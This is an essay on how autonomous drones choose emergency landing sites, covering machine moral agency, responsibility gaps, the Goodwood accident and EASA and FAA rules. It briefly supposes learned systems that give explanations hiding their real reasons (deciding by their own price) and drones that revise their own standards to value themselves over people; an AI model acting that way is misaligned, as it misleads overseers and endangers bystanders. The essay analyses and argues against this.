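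Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, also find it plausible that robots will lack empathy and other capacities that people need for moral decisions. But there may be other ways to make such decisions. Similarly, people recognise faces partly because they grew up among them, but a camera system recognises faces in a different way.

Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, because some experience of pain is enough. A being with no experience of pain might still learn which injuries are worse than others, since doctors and injured people have written much about it. She would say that it had learned facts about pain without understanding why pain matters. That seems reasonable, but a drone could choose the right field with only the facts. She doubts that it would do so reliably because of the earlier problem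 with stand-ins such as crying, which engineers can test for.

### Judging the drone by what it does

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that artificial agents can be moral agents without minds. They call this "mind-less morality", according to Véliz, who disagrees with them. They count an agent as morally accountable for an action if the agent is the source of it and the action causes moral good or evil. To be morally responsible, the agent would also need the right intentions.

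Under this definition, a drone that lands on someone could be accountable but not responsible. Véliz objects that morality is about evaluation, so if we call something a moral agent, we must be able to praise or blame it. She also finds it irrelevant that a machine can act without human help, since a tornado can too.

Some of this disagreement is about what "accountable" means. Véliz uses it to mean answerable to other people, while Floridi and Sanders use it to mean something closer to being the source of the harm. Their meaning is useful to a fleet manager, who doesn't need to blame a drone to ground it for repeatedly landing in occupied fields. But the manager would also ground a drone with a cracked propeller, so being the source of a harm doesn't show that a drone made a moral judgment.

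Anyone who judges agency by behaviour also has to decide how closely to examine the drone. The watcher on the road sees no difference between the two drones, but an investigator who repeats the emergency with people in the field will find one, and so will an engineer who reads the software. If only the single landing counts, the map drone is as much a moral agent as the comparing drone, which makes the idea of moral agency rather empty. The comparing drone does have something the map drone lacks if behaviour in many different emergencies counts.

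Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use the term "functional morality" for something in between. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) uses it to distinguish limited systems that are functionally moral from full moral agents. Graff complains that critics such as Sparrow and Véliz don't always make clear which of the two they think is impossible. Graff focuses on functionally moral systems, and asks whether machines can have the moral sensitivity that seems necessary to do the right thing reliably.

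A drone could have more or less of this sensitivity. One drone might detect people only when they are moving. Another might also detect a child lying in the shade, and a better one might infer that the flat roof is above a classroom. A still more sensitive drone could also take into account that the organisers had promised spectators a safe place to stand. Each improvement would make people safer or their treatment fairer, and none requires the drone to have feelings.

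Being able to respond to criticism might be another improvement. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot should be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them properly, because it will sometimes make mistakes. Véliz thinks that punishing a robot would be only for show, since it values nothing that we could take away. Both could be right, because a drone that avoided a footpath after residents complained would be better whether or not the complaint had hurt it.

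### Responding to reasons or imitating people who do

Purves and colleagues, Sparrow and Véliz all published these arguments before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Véliz wrote that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and can only program it. This is no longer literally true, because a language model told that there is a classroom under the roof may well choose a different site. But Oh and Demberg found that merely relabelling the options can also change a model's answer, even though the labels give it no reason to choose differently. A changed answer therefore shows that the model has responded to the reason only if irrelevant changes don't also change its answer.

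Rewording the same facts is therefore a useful test, but it isn't sufficient on its own. The map drone would pass it, because it flies to the same field whatever anyone says. A drone that responds to reasons must also change its landing site when the danger changes.

New cases are a harder test. Suppose a drone learned from photographs in which people in fields usually had picnic blankets. It may have learned to avoid the blankets instead of the people:

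| In the field | Map drone | Drone that avoids people | Drone that avoids blankets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lands | Lands | Lands |
| People with blankets | Lands | Goes elsewhere | Goes elsewhere |
| Blankets but no people | Lands | Lands | Goes elsewhere |
| People without blankets | Lands | Goes elsewhere | Lands |

Test photographs that resemble the training data would cover only the top two rows, where both learned drones do equally well. The bottom two rows show which drone responds to people. The blanket is a stand-in like Véliz's crying child, but the system learned this one by itself, and possibly nobody knows about it. Learning removes the need to write a complete list of rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the system has learned what matters.

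Researchers can also remove information and check whether a system's answers change. Hua and colleagues' system gave far fewer right answers without its list of nearby places, so the list influenced its choices. But it also missed some clues about the time of day, so it didn't respond to every relevant fact. Even a system that used the list well might have learned only that human annotators tend to reject sites near schools, without connecting this with children. Researchers could test for this by telling the system that the school had closed for good.

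Language models can also explain their choices, but a model trained on human explanations could produce a plausible one for almost any landing. To check whether a stated reason influenced the choice, a tester has to change the thing it refers to. If the drone's explanation is that the field is empty, the tester can put people in the simulated field and see whether the drone goes elsewhere. The tester should also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the drone's price. If raising the price from £5,000 to £50,000 makes the drone choose the park, the price influenced the choice and the explanation was incomplete.

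The reason a system gives for a decision can be factually mistaken and still be its real reason. GPT-5, for example, rejected a clear roof because it mistook pipes for birds. If it would have accepted the same roof without the pipes, its explanation was wrong about the roof but right about why it refused to land, and the fault was in its vision. A drone that says it is protecting the public but decides based on its own price has a fault in its priorities, and its explanation hides that fault.

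Passing all these tests would show that the drone's choices depend on danger to people, and that its explanations are a good guide to its choices. It wouldn't refute Véliz, because a moral zombie would, by definition, pass them too. It also wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who thinks no output could settle what is inside a machine. The tests still matter to the people below, because a drone that has learned to avoid blankets instead of people will eventually land on someone sitting on the grass.

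## What changes when no human makes the choice

If the drone that avoids picnic blankets lands on someone, nobody chose that landing. Its engineers wanted it to avoid people, and its operator presumably did too. A pilot in an emergency sets the priorities, looks at the ground and decides within a minute or so. With an autonomous drone, different people and programs do these things at different times.

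Most of the human judgment therefore happens before the flight. Designers rank the harms, operators choose routes and store landing sites, and regulators decide which flights may go ahead. But some of the judgment no longer happens at all. If an operator has stored a school field as a landing site and a drone lands there during sports day, nobody has considered whether it should land among those children, as a pilot looking at the field almost certainly would have.

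### Deciding before the flight

A design team has time to run simulations, consult residents and change its mind. Regulators can also remove some of the hardest cases by keeping drones away from crowds. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* summarizes proposed US rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, under which companies could fly over people but not over concerts, sporting events or crowded parks.

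Software is also more consistent than pilots, which is mostly good. In an invented example, pilots choose badly in 50 out of 1,000 emergency landings, each for a different reason. Software chooses badly in only 20, but always because it mistakes a snow-covered playground for a field. The software is safer overall, but children who play in the snow bear all the remaining danger. But unlike with a thousand pilots, the company could correct the fault in its whole fleet after the first such landing.

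The designers do not know the actual scene. They may have good reason to ban a drone absolutely from landing on a hospital helipad, because a helicopter might need it at any moment. But the helipad might be closed and fenced off for resurfacing when it is the only empty ground a failing drone can reach. A pilot who knew about the closure would break the rule and land there. Dennis and colleagues' ranking gives a drone some of this freedom by letting it break a listed rule to avoid a worse harm, but an absolute ban would leave the drone only the busy car park next door to land in.

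People don't always use their discretion well, though. The pilot of the Lake Eola drone show let it continue after losing control of 43 drones, and a drone badly injured a boy at that show. If people are allowed to break a rule when they have a good reason, they might also break it for bad reasons, or for reasons that only seemed good at the time.

Deciding in advance may also leave less room for mercy, in the sense of treating people better than the rules require. If three teenagers climb into a strip that has been fenced off for emergency landings and marked with warning signs, a written policy might give them less protection because they ignored the signs. A pilot who saw them drinking beer there might wreck the aircraft in a hedge to spare them.

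The designers could achieve the same result by making the drone ignore how people came to be there. European law appears to support this. The EU drone regulation published by EUR-Lex (2025) counts anyone who isn't participating in the flight as an "uninvolved" person, which on a literal reading includes trespassers who have read the signs. A lenient rule would protect every such group, whereas a pilot's mercy depends on the pilot. Nobody would be deciding to be lenient to these particular teenagers, but they would seem to have no reason to object.

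### What pilots do

It would be unfair to compare a real drone with an imaginary pilot who always sees the ground clearly and puts strangers first. When an aircraft crashes in a field beside houses, witnesses often say that the pilot steered away from them. Some pilots surely have, but people tend to infer the pilot's intention from where the aircraft came down, which is weak evidence. In 2019 a large drone with no working controls fell about 40 m from occupied houses at Goodwood, in the south of England. If a pilot had died in that crash, people might well have credited the pilot with avoiding the houses.

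Suppose a pilot who tries to avoid the houses succeeds 95% of the time, and an aircraft nobody is steering misses them 80% of the time because most of the land is open. If we start with a 50% chance that the pilot was trying, learning that the aircraft missed the houses raises that chance to only about 54%.

Recordings of the pilot's voice or last control movements would be much better evidence. Even with these recordings, a deliberate turn towards a field is ambiguous, because flat, open ground usually gives the pilot the best chance of survival too. The choice shows more about his priorities when protecting himself would endanger people on the ground, for example if he can either land smoothly on a busy road or hit trees in an empty wood.

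A pilot who wants to survive has reason to head for open ground, which gives people below some protection even if the pilot never thinks about them. An empty drone has no survival instinct, so its designers have to design it to head for open ground.

Outsiders can easily misread what a crew is doing, as a landing in Colorado on 20 December 2025 shows. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that selects an airport and lands the aircraft itself, brought it down safely near Denver. The first report, AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, assumed that the pilot could no longer fly. AVweb later updated the report, attributing the activation to a conscious decision by the crew.

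FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* gives a slightly different account, in which the system activated automatically and the pilots chose to monitor it because flying conditions were complex. The magazine's older article on ethical choices said that a human still had to turn Autoland on. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* also reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and left the system engaged.

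People on the ground could not easily tell this from a flight with two unconscious pilots. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that the FAA said only that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the system had been activated. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes the aircraft's operator praising the pilots for their "exceptional judgment". If the later accounts are right, the pilots exercised much of that judgment by leaving the system in control.

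The landing is good evidence that software can take over an aircraft in a real emergency and bring it to a runway. It provides little evidence about how software would choose between a park and a road, because Autoland didn't have to decide whom to endanger. The King Air landed at the airport it was already heading for, and none of these accounts mentions any damage to its engines or controls.

### A pilot with no control left

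The Goodwood drone did have a human in charge. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a 95 kg electric quadcopter, three metres long, built as a scale model of a crewed racing aircraft. About 200 guests were watching a demonstration, most of them from a roof terrace. Just over a minute after take-off, the remote pilot was turning the drone when it levelled off without his command. He immediately told the colleague beside him, who tried to operate the "kill switch" meant to stop the motors. The switch had worked in the pre-flight check, but now it had no effect.

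The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, where airliners may circle while they wait to land at Gatwick. After about four and a half minutes its battery ran down and it fell into a wheat field, 700 m outside its permitted area, without hurting anyone. The wind had carried it away from a festival with 35,000 visitors.

For most of that time, the pilot could do nothing about where the drone would land. He could still move people out of its way, so he told the audience to take cover and warned the aerodrome's staff, who alerted approaching aircraft. These were sensible decisions. The choices that mattered to the people in the houses, however, came earlier:

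- The designers programmed the drone to hold its last throttle setting and level itself if it lost the pilot's signal. A quadcopter needs extra thrust to hold its height in a banked turn, and the same thrust makes it climb once it is level, which probably explains what the audience saw.
- They gave it no satellite positioning and no way to return home. The regulator hadn't required either.
- They wired the kill switch so that the flight controls kept their power if the switch itself lost power. The link to the switch also worked in only one direction, so nobody could tell that the connection had failed until they tried to use it.
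- After the company's other drone landed hard the day before, the team moved its electronics into this one. They didn't report that accident, although the rules required it.
- The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, approved the flights without meeting the company or inspecting the drone. The company's safety document contained several untrue statements.

The wiring was a moral choice, whether or not anyone saw it as one. If it had been wired the opposite way, a dead switch would have cut the motors at once. This would have been much safer over the empty runway but could have been disastrous above the guests. An engineer can't avoid the choice by leaving out the switch, because then the drone flies on until its battery runs out.

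According to Silicon UK's *Drone ‘Entered Gatwick Airspace’ After Losing Control*, 13 of the investigators' 15 recommendations were addressed to the CAA. That seems appropriate, since the person holding the controls had so little influence over the accident.

### The supervisor on the ground

Companies that plan to carry passengers without a pilot aboard still intend to keep a person involved. Wisk's Lovegren told Flying that its air taxis would always have an operator on the ground, with a display like an air traffic controller's. The operator would monitor the flight and direct where it goes, but the aircraft could make "immediate decisions in the name of safety", for example when something fails. Wisk also uses the FAA's pilot training standards as a guide, so that its rules cover everything a pilot does.

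This division of work is sensible, but choosing a crash site doesn't fit clearly into either part. The choice determines where the aircraft goes, which is supposed to be the operator's job, but it may have to happen immediately.

A drone sinking at 6 m/s from a height of 120 m has 20 seconds left. If its supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice the alarm and 10 to study the picture and choose a site, and the signals take another second, the drone has 4 seconds to get there. At a sideways speed of 10 m/s, it can reach a site up to 40 m away. Software that chose in one second could reach a site up to 190 m away, so it would have many more sites to choose from, though the supervisor might choose better.

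Signal delay matters less here than thinking time, unless the supervisor tries to steer by hand. If the picture is half a second old and a command takes another half-second to arrive, the drone will by then be 10 m past where the supervisor saw it. A command to turn could send it into a wall, but a command to land on the shop roof would still make sense, provided the drone can find the roof by itself.

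The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups objected to the proposed US rules because staff overseeing flights could give only high-level commands through an automated system, which would effectively rule out manual flying. High-level commands are probably better than manual flying for choosing a landing site over a slow connection. But at Goodwood the drone stopped responding to its controls altogether, so a supervisor giving high-level commands would have been no better off than the pilot with his transmitter.

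One person may also be supervising many drones, which looks manageable if their faults are independent. If a supervisor has 20 drones and each has an emergency once in 10,000 flight hours, the chance that a second drone gets into trouble within a minute of the first is about 1 in 32,000. But a storm or radio interference can affect all the drones together, as happened at Docklands, where almost 400 lost contact within twenty seconds, far too many for a supervisor to choose a landing site for each. Drones therefore need a good plan of their own for these shared emergencies, when the least human help is available.

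Guidelines written for the European Commission, which Flying also discusses, suggest that an AI system might ask a human operator before continuing. But while a falling drone waits for an answer, landing sites go out of reach. It would be better for the drone to head for the best site it has found, tell the supervisor, and change course if the supervisor objects in time. The lack of an objection wouldn't necessarily mean the supervisor had approved the landing, since he may have been looking at another drone.

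### Whether anyone is to blame

If the supervisor was looking elsewhere and the software chose the site, it may be hard to say who deserves blame for an injury. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a problem they associate with Andreas Matthias, who wrote about machines that learn in 2004. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
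2. When a learned system meets a new situation, its makers and users may be unable to control or predict what it does.
3. The machine isn't the kind of thing that can be blamed.
4. So there may be nobody to blame.

Whether we can blame the engineers depends on what they could have foreseen. They didn't know that their drone had learned to avoid blankets, but they could easily have known that a system tested only on photographs like its training data might have learned the wrong thing, so we can blame them for testing it badly. It is harder to blame them if they tested it thoroughly for years and it then failed in a way nobody had imagined. In that case perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a part breaks because of a flaw that no inspection could have found. The injured person should still get compensation, which doesn't depend on finding someone to blame.

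In the University of Bern's September 2026 interview, *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?*, the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says autonomy alone doesn't make a system responsible. It would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions, and she doesn't believe current systems do. Her colleague Sebastiano Panichella, who develops safety tests for drones and robots, would instead hold users responsible if they misuse a machine, and manufacturers if they design it badly.

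Panichella also suggests that language models might be different, because they have passed the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. He thinks one could argue that they make decisions and act independently. Hoffmann-Kolss replies that a language model has no opinions or desires of its own and behaves exactly as it was trained to.

Her argument is the stronger one, since a machine could pass for a person just by imitating one. But a machine can act "exactly as it was trained to" without doing what its trainers intended. The drone that avoids blankets is acting as it was trained to, and its engineers would be horrified. Her remark helps to rule out blaming the machine, but it doesn't settle who is responsible.

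Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven replied in 2018 with the concept of "meaningful human control". They argued that people can control a machine without steering it if two conditions hold. The machine's behaviour has to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people who design and use it. At least one of those people also has to understand what the machine can do and recognise that they will have to answer for its behaviour.

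A comparing drone could satisfy both conditions without a radio link if it went where its designers would want it to go, and if a named engineer knew its limits and accepted responsibility for them. The Goodwood drone failed the first condition as soon as it stopped responding, even though its pilot was on the airfield holding a transmitter. So a person at a control desk is not enough for this kind of control, and is not always necessary.

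The second condition also explains why it is wrong to blame whoever happens to be on duty. The remote pilot at Docklands didn't know that his computer displayed the wind speed. A company could hire a supervisor who knows even less and give him a button to land the drone, mainly so that he would take the blame for any crash.

Both conditions can be met only in part, because no drone tracks every relevant fact and no engineer completely understands a large learned model, and it is unclear how fully they must be met. Still, a company can work toward them before a crash, whereas the idea of a responsibility gap mostly describes the difficulty of assigning responsibility afterwards.

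Goodwood had the opposite of a gap, since several people could each have prevented the accident. Hoffmann-Kolss studies cases like this, where many contributors produce one harm and each one's contribution has to be identified. Their shares needn't add up to 100%. If either a proper inspection or a working kill switch would have kept the drone away from the houses, the regulator is no less at fault because the engineers were also at fault.

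### Who answers under current rules

The National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains that the US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, make the remote pilot in command responsible for compliance. The proposed Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, would move most of that responsibility to the company. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes this as a change from certifying individuals to holding organisations accountable.

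For larger or riskier operations, the company would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. The FAA would decide case by case whether a company may fly several drones at once, and the company would need procedures for when it loses contact with them.

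DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry relies on technology partly because drones "do not carry a responsible person". The proposal sensibly places the duty on the people who choose the equipment and train the staff, because those decisions give them more influence over most emergency landings than a coordinator with 20 seconds to act.

The FAA's Part 108 rule wasn't final as of 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). It had been under White House review since 10 July, and the FAA's legal deadline was 7 December. Until it takes effect, companies flying beyond visual range under Part 107 need individual waivers, and the pilot in command remains responsible.

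European law uses "autonomous" more narrowly than engineers often do. The regulation on EUR-Lex defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene. A Wisk air taxi with a working link to its operator wouldn't count, however many decisions it made by itself. The definition, taken literally, would cover the Goodwood drone after it stopped responding, even though it couldn't choose anything.

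EASA, the European aviation safety agency, said in 2020 that autonomous drones may not fly in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior permission. They may fly in the "specific" and "certified" categories, where the authorities can check them more thoroughly. According to EASA's *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, the operator is the person or company that owns or rents the drone. The remote pilot is a separate role, though one person may hold both. When no remote pilot can intervene, the operator is the obvious party to answer to the regulator.

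These rules mainly determine who has to satisfy the aviation authorities. The liability law where the drone comes down determines who pays an injured person, and a court may consider the manufacturer's liability as well as the operator's.

Either way, someone will have to reconstruct what happened. Under the US proposal, operators would record each flight's path, landing location and the names of assigned staff, and would report unplanned landings. The FAA's summary doesn't mention keeping the estimates that the software compared, so an investigator might not be able to find out why the drone landed on a road.

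## How much a system must learn to choose well

A bad landing is easier for an investigator to explain when less of the drone's behaviour comes from training, so designers have a reason to use no more learning than a good choice requires. There is no agreed scale for how much that is. The six degrees in the table below are this report's own, chosen for convenience. Each row adds an ability to those above it.

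| What the drone has learned | A landing it handles | A landing it gets wrong | A test of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it flies to a stored site | A fenced field that is nearly always empty | The same field during a fair | Count the people at each site at many different hours |
| To recognise people and terrain | A park with a picnic at one end | An empty road outside a school, a minute before the children leave | Compare its detections with the people actually there, including those lying down or in shade |
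| To read the situation, such as school hours or a match | The school road, which it now avoids | A footpath with a walker, because its makers overvalued the drone | Change one fact, such as the time, and see whether its estimates change correctly |
| To set the weights between harms | A greenhouse, which it breaks to spare a cyclist | A poor district, because the people surveyed cared less about it | Ask the people at risk to judge its choices in new cases |
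| To notice that a rule doesn't fit | A helipad closed for resurfacing | A working helipad that merely looks closed | Mix real exceptions with misleading ones |
| To revise its own standards | A river, after it concludes that its makers overvalued the drone | A group of trespassers, after it concludes that they matter less | None that people agree on |

### When people have already set the weights

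Suppose residents, the operator and the regulator have agreed how much each kind of harm matters. To choose the less populated area, as Foot's pilot does, the drone has to estimate how many people will be at each site when it lands and how badly it would hurt them. These are factual estimates, and the drone can compare them by arithmetic. A drone that can recognise people and assess the situation should therefore be able to make the pilot's choice without learning any moral weights.

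A flood at night would be a hard test of this claim. Suppose 300 villagers take refuge on a one-hectare sports field that the drone's map shows as empty. With the figures from the earlier park example (a struck area of 10 m² and a 50% chance of death for anyone hit), landing on the field would cause an expected 0.15 deaths. This is thirty times the figure for the housing area, but a drone relying on the map would calculate zero.

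By day, a drone that recognised people would detect the crowd and land elsewhere. At night the villagers are under tents and tarpaulins, so the camera may show only canvas. The software might even label the tents as buildings and treat the people inside as protected. A drone that could interpret the situation might infer from the flood warning and the parked buses that the tents are full. It might also infer that the villagers' houses are empty, so the street may be the best place to land tonight even though it was the worst yesterday.

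The drone doesn't need a new moral standard for this, because the rule about minimising deaths still applies. If the designers had instead written "use the sports field in an emergency", the drone would have to detect that the rule had failed. Rules about harm need fewer exceptions than rules about places, but applying them depends more on getting the facts right.

The earlier choice between cutting a hospital's power line and risking a person's life is harder because it involves different kinds of harm. A drone that ranks people above infrastructure will cut the line even to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one walker.

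Now suppose the drone also knows that the hospital's backup generator fails to start 1 time in 100, and that a failure would kill 0.2 patients on average. Cutting the line would then cause an expected 0.002 deaths, twenty times the expected deaths from landing near the walker. With the same priorities and better information, the drone lands near the walker.

More information doesn't always settle the choice. If the generator is certain to work, the power cut might only force the hospital to postpone forty non-urgent operations. Someone still has to decide how that compares with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death. If the people who set the weights never considered postponed operations, the drone will give them a weight, possibly zero, that nobody chose.

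Reading the situation is enough for choosing the less populated area, and for other choices where the relevant harm is danger to people. It isn't enough when the agreed weights leave out something important. Even then, it seems better for people to add the missing weight beforehand than for the drone to learn it, because people can spend a month on the question.

### Whether unforeseen cases need open-ended judgment

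Others think that no set of facts and weights can prepare a machine for everything. The US Navy's process for qualifying helicopter commanders reflects a similar view about people. Costello and Xu's *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (2020) describes how candidates must complete a training syllabus, pass an oral board and earn their commanding officer's trust. Any pilot can complete a simple mission when everything goes to plan, so the officer has to judge how the candidate will cope when it doesn't.

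The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people can anticipate what will happen next. It says an AI system, by contrast, may stop giving answers or make one up without alerting anyone when it is outside the conditions it was designed for. *Flying* likewise observed that machines couldn't yet find creative solutions to unanticipated problems.

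Suppose a drone is descending towards a roof when a man at the edge starts waving both arms. He may be saying hello, or he may be warning the drone off because there are workers under a weak skylight. A pilot would probably guess which from how he was waving, but designers are unlikely to have written a rule for this situation.

This is a good reason to want broad understanding in a drone, but most of the understanding it needs here is factual. Once it knows what the man means, it can decide what to do using its ordinary priorities. The closed helipad is a better example for the other side because the rule itself is the problem. The drone would need to notice that the rule doesn't fit the situation and have permission to break it.

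Letting a drone break a rule could easily do more harm than good. Suppose a rule leads to a bad landing in 100 of 20,000 emergencies. A drone that detects 80 of these and breaks the rule prevents 80 bad landings. But if it also breaks the rule wrongly in 1% of the other 19,900 emergencies, it causes 199 bad landings. It would do better than a drone that always follows the rule only if it wrongly broke the rule in less than about 0.4% of those 19,900 emergencies.

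Designers could have the drone follow its rule even when it detects that the rule doesn't suit the situation, and record the problem so that engineers can decide whether to change the rule. This wouldn't help anyone hurt in the first landing, but it could protect people in later ones.

Letting a drone revise its own standards is harder to defend. We would gain little if the new standard agreed with ours. If it differed, we would need to know before an emergency landing whether the change had corrected a mistake or introduced one, and we would have no easy way to tell.

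The Cockpit Association concludes that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. Under that principle, a drone with 20 seconds left and no pilot aboard would often have to follow a rule that humans chose before the flight rather than use open-ended judgment.

### Why approval favours learning that stops before the flight

A frozen model does not change after training. It can still respond to a new camera image or a message about a football match, but it always processes them in the same way. A model with continuing learning, often called online learning, would keep changing while in service.

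EASA's 2024 concept paper covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them. EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules take the same approach. Models learn offline, and companies update them through controlled, documented changes.

The main reason is that a test result applies only to the version tested. If a drone changes its own software after every flight, its approval rests on tests of software it no longer runs. A fleet of a thousand drones could also become a thousand slightly different systems, and after a crash an investigator would have to work out what that particular drone had learned.

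Emergencies are also poor training examples, because a bad choice can turn out well. Suppose landing in a certain crowd has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting someone. Nine out of ten such landings would look like successes, so a drone trained on the outcomes could easily learn to treat crowds as safe. Engineers reviewing the same landings would see that the drone had been lucky.

A frozen model trained before a housing estate was built may handle the estate badly until the next update, so the agency also wants companies to monitor approved systems in service. It expects evidence, which it calls "learning assurance", that engineers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model works well enough on data it wasn't trained on. Companies also have to define the conditions the model is meant for and train it on data that represent them. For a drone's landing software, those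 conditions might include snow, dusk and crowded beaches.

### EASA's levels and proposals

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI. Its earlier concept paper divides the highest one into 3A and 3B. The examples here are invented:

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Software sorts aerial photographs for an archive |
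| 1 | A person decides and acts, with help from the AI | A screen highlights people near each site, and the remote pilot picks one |
| 2 | The AI can choose and act, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time | The drone heads for a roof while its supervisor watches |
| 3A | The AI has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely | The drone picks a roof and alerts someone who is supervising twenty drones |
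| 3B | The AI decides and acts with no human involvement | The drone picks a roof after losing its radio link |

These levels measure a system's authority rather than its learning. The same learned person detector could be part of a Level 1 system or a Level 3B one, depending on how its output is used. A drone's level could also change during a flight. If a Level 2 drone loses its link in an emergency, nobody can oversee it, so in practice it becomes Level 3B. Designers would have to show that it chooses well at that level too.

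On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it says sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal is meant to connect these specifications to existing aviation rules. By the end of May 2026 it hadn't appeared in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, and the agency's September paper mentions only the first. EASA lists drone makers among those the planned rules would affect.

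In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft is guidance, not a rule proposal. It covers Level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects to approve 3B systems in 2050. According to the 2024 paper, EASA will at first refuse learned components in the two most safety-critical classes of aircraft software. Software that chooses where an air taxi crashes could well fall into one of those classes.

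### Evidence for a single decision

Donald Costello, a US Navy commander, and Huan Xu, an aerospace engineer at the University of Maryland, proposed a way to gather evidence for one decision that normally needs a qualified pilot, landing a large helicopter at a place with no helipad. The Navy's uncrewed Fire Scout helicopter doesn't make this decision, because if it loses its link it flies to a preplanned point and lands without evaluating the site.

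Costello and Xu interviewed senior officers, followed junior pilots through their training, and reduced the decision to eight checks:

1. The site has a clear circle 75 feet across.
2. The slope is at most 5 degrees lengthways and 2 degrees sideways.
3. Nothing in the circle would obstruct a safe landing.
4. The headwind is between 2 and 20 knots and the crosswind is under 5.
5. The helicopter has at least 10% more power than it needs.
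6. The site is below 3,000 feet.
7. There is a safe route in.
8. There is a safe route out.

Each check has two possible results, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and the software may land the aircraft only if the site passes all eight checks. It keeps checking during the approach. If any check fails, the aircraft leaves by the escape route and starts again, or returns to base when fuel runs low.

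The software is free to choose within these limits. On an empty football field in calm weather, it could land anywhere between the two 15-yard lines. Nobody could predict exactly where, but a certifying official wouldn't need to, because the evidence concerns what the helicopter will not do.

Costello and Xu wrote the conditions in a formal language and checked their logic with PVS, a program that tests each step of a proof. They also tried the model on eleven invented landing sites. It accepted the one that met every condition and rejected the other ten, which each failed one. This was a useful check for mistakes, but the result was expected because the rule requires every condition to be met. Four naval commanders agreed that the checks would be sufficient if the assumptions behind them held, but they had helped to write the requirements, so they weren't independent reviewers.

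Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions. The third check, for instance, assumes the software can distinguish a tumbleweed, which the rotor will blow away, from a bush that could tip the helicopter over. Costello and Xu say that their analysis isn't a formal verification of the software, and that simulation and flight tests would have to follow.

The method would also need changes for an emergency. A failing drone may be unable to leave and try again, and every site within reach may fail at least one check. The protocol treats a site with slightly too much crosswind the same as one that fails all eight checks, so it can't pick the least bad site. It doesn't count people either. Someone inside the circle would presumably be an obstruction, but a crowd just outside it wouldn't affect the result.

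A drone's designers could still divide the work the same way. They could prove that the written part of the software never picks a site with detected people when it can reach one without. They would then have to measure how often the learned part fails to detect people, because a proof about the rule doesn't cover detection errors.

### Three thousand emergencies

Suppose a drone has a probability p of choosing badly in any emergency. If the emergencies are independent, the chance that it makes no bad choices in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

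(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np is about 3, which gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system handles 300 emergencies without a bad choice, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is no higher than about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 emergencies without a bad choice, or about 4,700 if the system makes one.

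If Amazon's drones had two emergency landings a year, as in the earlier estimate, 3,000 landings would take 1,500 years. Testers could stage ten a day and finish in 300 days, but the formula works only if the trials have the same mix of places, faults, weather and crowds as real emergencies. Landing 3,000 times on one airfield at noon would show very little about landing in a town at dusk. After a major update to the model, the testers might have to start again.

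A cheaper test would be to have drones on ordinary deliveries choose an emergency landing place without landing there. With one choice per flight, Amazon's fleet would make 3,000 choices in about half a day. At two minutes each, people would need 100 hours to judge them. This would test the software on real streets, but only with aircraft in working order, and the reviewers might miss a sleeping child that the software also missed.

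### What simulation can add

Simulation lets engineers run thousands of emergencies overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. They can also repeat an emergency with one change, such as moving a crowd from the park to the road. Parimal Kopardekar, who directs NASA's Aeronautics Research Institute, told Flying that he expects a large role for "digital twins", virtual copies of an aircraft's systems flying in a copy of real airspace. He thinks good results over a long period could provide enough assurance to use the systems in the real world.

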